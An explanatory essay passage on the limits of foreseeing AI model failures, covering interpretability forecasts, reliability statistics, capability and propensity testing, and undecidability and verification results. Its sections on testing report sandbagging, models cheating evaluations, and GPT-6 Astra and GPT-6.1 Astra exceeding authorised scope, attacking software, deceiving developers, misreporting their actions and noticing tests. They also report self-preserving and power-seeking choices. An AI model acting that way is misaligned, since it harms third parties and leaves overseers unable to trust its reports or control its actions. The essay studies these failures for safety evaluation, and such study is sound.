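Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The probe's results show why researchers have to test such methods on unfamiliar questions. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A developer who had tested only on those questions would have picked the probe, which nearly stopped working when the currency changed.

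This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism carries over to new inputs, but it mostly supports monitoring, because the method can't be used to predict whether an answer will be wrong until the question is known. It would also raise many false alarms. Suppose the developer sets a threshold that catches three-quarters of the wrong answers about lira prices and also flags a quarter of the right ones, which is roughly what a score of 0.856 allows. If the model makes nine mistakes in a hundred questions, she would get about 30 alarms, of which about seven would be real.

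Before release, she would have to invent the questions, but she could run the method on thousands of them without paying anyone to work out the correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar for people who build tests.

### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to forecasting. They trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets, using examples that fit two rules equally well. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it matches. Every training string obeyed both rules or neither, so the networks never saw a string like "))((", which obeys only the counting rule.

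All the networks classified familiar strings with at least 99 per cent accuracy, but some accepted every new string while others rejected nearly all of them. In some cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples moved a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. A developer could not have learned which kind of network she had by testing it only on familiar strings.

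Using only familiar strings, the researchers then examined the networks' attention heads, which determine how much information a network takes from each position in the text. In some networks, a head gave clearly different weight to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Li and colleagues predicted that networks with such a head would apply the nesting rule to new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those predicted to follow the nesting rule did so, and the method identified 68 per cent of all those that followed it. The 96 per cent slightly overstates how useful the heads are for prediction, since few two-layer networks preferred the counting rule anyway, but the researchers report that the heads add information beyond the number of layers and other training settings.

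They repeated the study with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, because here they are the same word. The presence of a head that picked out the main clause's verb predicted that a network would follow the main-clause rule on new sentences, with a precision of 76 per cent, and identified 85 per cent of the networks that did.

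When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in the bracket networks, networks with one common type of head applied the nesting rule better. This type of head was a reliable sign that a network would apply the rule, even though the head worked against it. The finding separates Matthias's two starting conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control. A developer can know what her network will do from a reliable sign, but to control it she needs to know the cause. A developer who removed these heads to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

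### Why a correct explanation can fail on new inputs

An explanation that is right about every case researchers have examined may still give wrong predictions if a different mechanism takes over on new inputs. Li and colleagues trained 30 single-layer bracket networks without weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights the network doesn't need. Of these, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. None did this with familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors. The researchers suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. An engineer who correctly described how such a network handles familiar strings would have had no reason to mention the shortcut.

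Networks may also contain backup mechanisms. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24). So an experiment on familiar inputs can make a component look unimportant when the network depends on it for other inputs. A component can also change its role. On familiar strings, some heads favoured either the violating positions or the others, depending on how the string ended, but a quarter of these heads consistently favoured the violating positions on new strings.

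Other explanations fail because they cover only part of what determines the answer. The exam questions in Huang and colleagues' study come from 57 subjects, including international law and abstract algebra, and the researchers could describe only the multiple-choice format they share. Knowing how a model turns its chosen option into a letter hardly helps to predict whether it can answer a question about law. On familiar exam questions, the researchers' causal methods did no better than the model's own confidence. They also found internal states that strongly affected the answer but hardly helped to predict errors, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it makes a mistake later.

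Finally, an explanation fitted to known cases may fail on new ones. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training examples mention only male doctors and no other men. A unit in the network is active whenever the Spanish translation needs a masculine article. It could represent "doctor" or "male", and the examples are consistent with both. The unit is working correctly if it represents "male", but if it represents "doctor", the model will call a female doctor "el doctor", which is a bias worth fixing. Lee and colleagues also cite a similar case with a real model, in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for refusing requests in text formatted as chat, and the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

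One paper rates four families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used to make predictions, and concludes that none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe" for prediction, while explanations based on attention fail all three. The verdict on attention seems too harsh given what Li and colleagues predicted from attention patterns, at least for very small networks.

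### What would count as foresight

To show foresight, researchers would have to derive a prediction from familiar inputs, commit to it, and then test it on inputs nobody had tried. The prediction would have to name a kind of failure and the conditions for it. For example, they might predict that when two firms have similar names and only one has been accused of fraud, a search assistant will attribute the accusation to the other in about one answer in fifty. The researchers would have to count the failures they missed as well as those they predicted, and their predictions would have to be better than those from simpler methods, such as checking the model's confidence or extrapolating from ordinary test results.

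Li and colleagues meet most of these conditions, but they had built the task and knew both rules in advance, whereas a developer usually doesn't know the alternatives. Li and colleagues mention one experiment on a language model that comes close to the standard. Wes Gurnee and co-workers studied how a model counts, inspected its attention patterns and worked out an input that would mislead it, rather like an optical illusion. They predicted one kind of failure, but a single success doesn't show how many other kinds the method would miss.

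A competition now under way, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), may provide a broader test. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems solve olympiad-level problems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as rephrasing, renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. The entry must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after changes of that type. The organisers plan to use at least eight models and 180 problems, half of them never published.

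Their preliminary trials suggest there is plenty to predict. GPT-5.2 solved one geometry problem every time in its original wording but 60 per cent of the time after rephrasing. On another problem, typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60 to 30 per cent. The organisers chose these examples because the drops were large, so these examples don't show how common such drops are.

The starting methods are weak. On a sample using one model with eight billion weights, a probe reached 58.37 per cent accuracy, with a spread of 7.5 points, where guessing gives 50. A method based on the model's uncertainty while it reasons reached 69.23 per cent, with a spread of about 10 points. The rules allow entrants to use such confidence signals and other statistics that require no understanding of a mechanism, so a high score alone won't prove that interpretability produced it. There are no results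 yet. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website gives 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries, and the organisers intend to publish the final ranking on 1 December.

### New abilities and larger models

A developer also needs to know what a model will be able to do after more training. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this requires a different kind of research, because most methods describe a finished network, while a forecast must describe how mechanisms form and change during training. The ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt tends to appear together with a particular attention mechanism, so the mechanism might be an early sign of it. Some studies also suggest that further training mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has, or hides abilities in a way that simple changes can reverse. If that holds generally, engineers could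 look for dangerous abilities before anyone brings them out. But many abilities involve a long series of steps, and current methods mostly explain one predicted word at a time.

A mathematical proof would give more certainty than any forecast from examples. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have, with great difficulty, used ideas from interpretability to prove limits on the accuracy of a single-layer network on an artificial task. They think the field is far from being able to prove any interesting property of a large general-purpose model.

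It is doubtful how far the successful forecasts carry over to the largest commercial models. Li and colleagues' bracket networks have between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, so the researchers could train hundreds of them to learn which internal signs accompany which behaviour. A company can't afford to do that with its largest models. Li and colleagues expect random variation and single attention heads to matter less in larger models, but still to matter. They also warn that useful structure is harder to recognise when nobody knows the possible rules beforehand. According to Barez and colleagues, developers of increasingly powerful systems still don't fully understand how those systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

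Counterfactual simulation has better prospects, since it needs only one model and a known mechanism. Huang and colleagues ran it on a model of moderate size, and used larger ones only to check that confidence scores don't become much more informative with scale. They see possible uses in narrow products that follow similar steps from input to output each time, such as software that writes medical records by inserting references to structured data. The maker of such a product could plausibly learn enough about its mechanism to anticipate some of its errors. But a general search assistant uses many mechanisms, most of which nobody has described.

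## How much can testing reveal before release?

Developers can rarely work out how a large model will fail from its mechanisms, so before release they rely mostly on setting it tasks and counting the failures. They can do this without understanding the network. If a search assistant wrongly accuses a firm of fraud in 3 of 10,000 trial searches, its maker knows that the fault exists and roughly how common it is, even if nobody can find the weights responsible. It is less clear what the maker knows if all 10,000 searches go well.

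### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers make it try, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when they leave it to choose. Testers measure capability when they tell a model to break into a computer network. To measure its propensity to do so, they can give it some other job, tell it which machines it may touch and count how often it breaks into others anyway. The false accusations in the Munich case were a matter of propensity, because no user had asked for them.

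In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published the results of a capability evaluation called Zero Energy. AISI simulated a fictional company's network, without deliberately adding a way in, and told models to gain administrative control of the part used for research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

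Sol's failures are harder to interpret than Astra's successes. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the testers didn't bring it out with the instructions, tools and time they used. Computing limits also affect the results of tests on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computation an agent can use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards even the Astra results as a minimum.

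A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting it in an auditing game. So a company's claim that its model can't do something dangerous is only as reliable as the attempt to make the model do it. Under the "should have known" half of the epistemic condition, a developer has a poor excuse for not knowing what its model could do if its testers gave up after an hour when attackers could spend a week.

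Successes need checking too. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may mean that a model found a way round the task. In Zero Energy, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. The result therefore shows what they could do from partly inside the network, but not whether they could have got there from outside.

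### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, wrote the chance of at least one failure in n uses as

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of no failure at all is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how high p could be before such a lucky run becomes implausible. If she draws the line at a 5 per cent chance, she has to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

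p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate. The table applies it to a product with 100 million uses a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
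| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

After three million trials without a failure, the true failure rate may be zero, but the company still can't rule out 100 failures a day in public use. To rule out more than one a day, it would need to test the system as many times as the public uses it in three days.

Small tests are much better at showing that a model often does something than at ruling out rare failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. By the same standard, 12 runs without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate of up to 22 per cent.

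Even the bounds in the table are optimistic, because they assume the trials resemble real use. If none of the three million test searches involved two firms with similar names, they don't show how the model handles such firms. Likewise, tests on familiar strings could not have shown how Li and colleagues' bracket networks would judge new ones. The graders also have to recognise failures, and a fluent accusation against an innocent firm looks like a good answer to anyone who doesn't check the facts.

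Butler and Finelli wrote about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the usual requirement was far stricter. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

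Engineers usually repair a program when a test exposes a fault, and they might hope to extrapolate from the program's falling failure rate. In one experiment Butler and Finelli use, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent over six stages of repair. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

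Developers also could not establish a very low failure rate by having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found many more simultaneous errors than independence would predict. A company that uses a second language model to check the first one's answers has to make a similar assumption, which seems doubtful if both models learned from much the same text.

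Other specialists agreed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini, who concluded in 1993 that nobody could confirm ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on software. The same paper notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level while recognising that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

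Modest reliability may be enough for a chatbot, and its maker can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it, 16 days of testing would meet even their strict requirement. But popular chatbots answer requests constantly, and long agent tasks are expensive to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs without a failure would cost about $500,000 and bound the failure rate at only one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million would cost about $500 million, not including the cost of checking the results.

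### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The rule of three counts every trial without a failure the same, no matter how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses the near misses to predict failures that the test was too small to show.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If a thousand queries each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent. But most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows.

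To predict how it will grow, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, suggests that in many cases the highest score among n queries will roughly follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = α + β ln n

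They fit α and β to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries they expect in public use, and convert the predicted score back into a probability.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A tester who asked each query once would almost certainly get no harmful answers. But if the straight line holds, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 3 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 18 per cent.

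The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most of these experiments they calculated how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, the figure was 72 per cent.

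Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they give developers a false sense of security. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores instead of following the highest ten.

In a more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 per cent of the time. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make a model choose answers that increased its own power or kept it running. Where no set in the test had made the harmful answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.14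 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it has to act.

An error of up to tenfold is tolerable if the developer is deciding whether to fix a fault before release, but harder to accept if she needs to promise a particular failure rate. Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries and their "public" queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, so their accuracy over billions of queries is unproven.

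Someone also has to specify a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. Once that is done, the method weakens the excuse that nothing went wrong in testing, because a developer can now use a test with no failures to estimate how likely the behaviour is after release.

### Do new abilities appear without warning?

Jones and colleagues forecast what will happen when more people use the same model. Since 2022, researchers have disputed a different question, whether the next model will have abilities that its predecessor lacked. That year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities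 of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see an ability appear suddenly, although the model had improved steadily at every step.

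This explanation accounts for many apparent jumps, but a developer can use it only if she knows in advance which steps to measure. She also has to consider whether the model can complete the whole task, because some harms, such as theft in a break-in, occur only if it does.

Overall progress in current models is fairly regular, but measurements of individual models are much less certain. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, based on how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift individual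 models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But a regular trend doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do next. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Specialists also misjudge particular tests. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did.

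Nobody has shown that new abilities are inherently unpredictable, but developers still can't reliably predict which ones the next model will have. They have to test each new model on tasks hard enough to reveal its abilities.

### When a model outgrows the test

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. In 2026, it ran short of tasks that were hard enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

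In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees that Mythos has exhausted the test. He points out that the headline figure requires success only half the time, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if METR requires 80 or 95 per cent. He is right that the 50 per cent horizon is a poor measure of reliability, which matters more when judging whether a product will harm someone. But a 50 per cent failure rate offers developers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can try again.

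The tasks also leave out much of what causes trouble in ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few have penalties for mistakes. A model with a 16-hour horizon on such tasks could still cause an accident in its first hour with a company's live database.

METR published a new version of its time horizon plot in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new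 AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Testers could therefore remove the ceiling by building a harder test, but that takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Until testers have a harder test, a developer has only a lower bound on what her model can do.

### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra revealed

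In capability tests before its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that the company therefore placed the model in its "critical" category for cyber risk, which requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

To study Astra's propensities, AISI gave it a security test in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked software outside the scope of the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In such an attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that others use. Astra also invented identities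 to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

At a rate that high, a few runs are enough to expose the problem. If runs are independent, a tester who watched ten would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one complete attack. For Sol, the chance would be about 50 per cent.

AISI also found that Astra often requested permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. An engineer could act on these findings, for example by requiring a person to answer requests for permission.

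The 29.2 per cent is not a forecast for ordinary customers, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. This is in line with AISI's practice of testing under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". The main limitation of the results, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at this, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

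Astra behaved much worse than its predecessor, Sol, in AISI's simulation, but better in OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. The two simulations' results are compatible because a propensity rate describes a model's behavior in a particular set of situations. Predicting how Astra will behave elsewhere requires deciding which simulation is more similar to the new setting.

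Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its tests, OpenAI revised the document to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Later that month, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, confirms that the company would not release it.

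OpenAI had something close to the foresight that responsibility requires. It knew which kinds of failure to expect and that they were worse than before, and it knew this early enough to act. It did not need to know which customer's files the model would have tampered with, or why training had made the model more deceptive. But outsiders can't judge how large the difference was. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, but the reports did not identify them.

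Deception and exceeding instructions were already familiar problems. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in assessing Astra and thinks testers could greatly expand this approach. But it warns that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this "an urgent and open technical question". People who read transcripts of a model's work may notice something they weren't looking for, but they can read only a small part of three million trials. An automated grader can cover more, but it counts only the failures that someone has specified.

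## Is complete foresight impossible in principle?

OpenAI could not have run enough trials to learn everything that GPT-6 Astra would do. Matthias made a stronger claim, that the maker of a learning machine is "in principle" unable to predict it, even with unlimited time and money. Several results from mathematics and computer science seem to support him. Few people dispute the mathematics, but it is less clear how much of it applies to trained networks, and whether it rules out all useful foresight or only complete foresight.

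### More prompts than anyone could try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices for each position, so the number of prompts of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each were a computer that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tried fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ prompts.

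A developer therefore can't foresee a model's behaviour by checking every input. But people know a lot about collections that are too large to check item by item. Anyone who has followed the proof knows that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, though nobody has added every pair.

Proofs of this kind also exist for networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a toy network with one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit passes on the number it receives if that number is positive, and otherwise puts out zero. Suppose one unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network subtracts the second result from the first:

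max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

If x is positive, the second unit outputs zero and the result is x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero, and subtracting −x gives x. Anyone who checks these two cases knows what the network will do with infinitely many inputs.

A large model is far less tidy, but it is still more regular than an arbitrary list of 10⁵⁰⁰ answers. Its weights fit into a file of a few terabytes, and that file determines how it responds to every prompt. A network can cover so many prompts with so few numbers only by reusing the same computations, as Haiku does when it uses one lookup feature to add any number ending in 6 to any number ending in 9. There are too many prompts to test them all, but that doesn't stop researchers from finding such regularities.

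### What no program can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly answer certain questions about all programs. One of these, the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever.

Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When the programmer gives D its own text, D therefore does the opposite of what H predicts D will do. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H can't exist.

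In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost any property of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide for every program whether it has the property.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply these results to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the brightest people. They imagine a program that runs another program, T, and then, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people. A perfect method for detecting harmful programs would show whether T stops and so solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist. To extend the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it could simulate any program and that its input is the state of the world, which might contain any program.

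The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. Many programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a cautious company can refuse to run any program its checker can't clear. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by definition, because they count a machine as contained only if its keepers block it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A company that accepts false alarms doesn't need to meet that definition.

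Their own illustration has since shown how people can get round such theorems. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size and a certain very simple type. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew the busy beaver among programs with five internal states, because researchers had failed to analyse about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof covering all of the nearly 17 trillion programs of that size. The proof confirmed that the existing leading candidate, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver. The collaborators used several special methods that together covered every case, without having a general method.

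The theorems probably do not apply to a language model at all. A network with fixed weights runs through its layers once for each word it produces, and the company limits the number of words, so it always stops. The length of its prompts is also limited, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A complete table of prompts and answers therefore exists mathematically, with probabilities in place of answers if the model samples its words at random. Nobody could write this table down, but any question about a finite table has a computable answer.

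The theorems become relevant again if an agent can store notes, read them later and run code, with no limit on its memory or number of steps. Such an agent could carry out any program, including ones like D. A company can avoid this by limiting the agent's memory and steps. A computer can then determine, in principle, whether the agent will do harm in a given simulated environment within a million steps, even if the only way is to run the simulation.

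### Proofs that exist but take too long to find

An answer that is computable in principle may still be impractical to compute. Katz and colleagues studied how to prove that a network has a desired property. An engineer writes the property as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and a program searches for an input that violates it. If the program shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

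They showed that this problem is NP-complete even for simple properties. An engineer can easily check a proposed violation by running the network on it. But nobody knows a method that finds violations quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The difficulty comes from units like those in the toy network, which either pass on their input or put out zero. Once the program fixes which units do which, it only has to solve linear inequalities, which a standard method does quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

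Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks of that size. The networks came from a prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 networks with 300 units each replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, a network might still give bad advice between two tested points.

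The new program, Reluplex, put off deciding whether a unit was on or off for as long as possible. Often it had to try both possibilities for only about a tenth of the units, and this settled the rest. It proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that engineers had noticed in simulations.

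Reluplex didn't always succeed. One property concerned the score that the networks give to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. A proof also helps only if people have written down the right property. For another property, Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, and the engineers then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and the property was too strict.

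Verification tools have improved since then. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The competition's problems have included image classifiers with millions of weights, and one of them, VGG-16, has about 138 million. But for networks that large, the tools usually have to prove only that slight changes to one particular picture don't alter the label. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16.

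Engineers would also struggle to state the property for a language model, a problem that faster computers won't solve. Whether an accusation of fraud is false depends on what the firm has done, so "Never falsely accuse a firm of fraud" isn't a condition on a network's numerical inputs and outputs.

Finding an explanation for a network's output can be as hard as finding a mathematical proof. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the search for circuits in simple layered networks, which also form part of every modern language model. One task is to find a small group of units that gives the same answer as the whole network when all the other units are switched off. This is NP-complete if the group has to match the network on a single input. If it has to match on every possible input, the task belongs to a class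 that computer scientists believe is even harder. The task remains hard when the network has few layers, and when the group only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

Some less ambitious tasks are easy. Given two lists of inputs, a program can quickly find the units that are strongly active for everything on one list and nothing on the other. It can also find a group of units that reproduces an answer and contains at least one unit the group needs to do so. An engineer could do this by switching off units one at a time until the answer changes. The units still on just before the change form the group. Many of them might be useless, and she would know only that the group works for the input she used. Adolfi and colleagues think that current automated methods are good at finding such groups. That would partly explain why a circuit can look right in every test and fail on other inputs.

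All these results describe the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. But trained networks might be easier than the worst case. Reluplex, for example, needed about 1.5 million on-or-off decisions in its longest set of proofs, whereas the worst case was 2³⁰⁰ for each network. For circuits, Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it.

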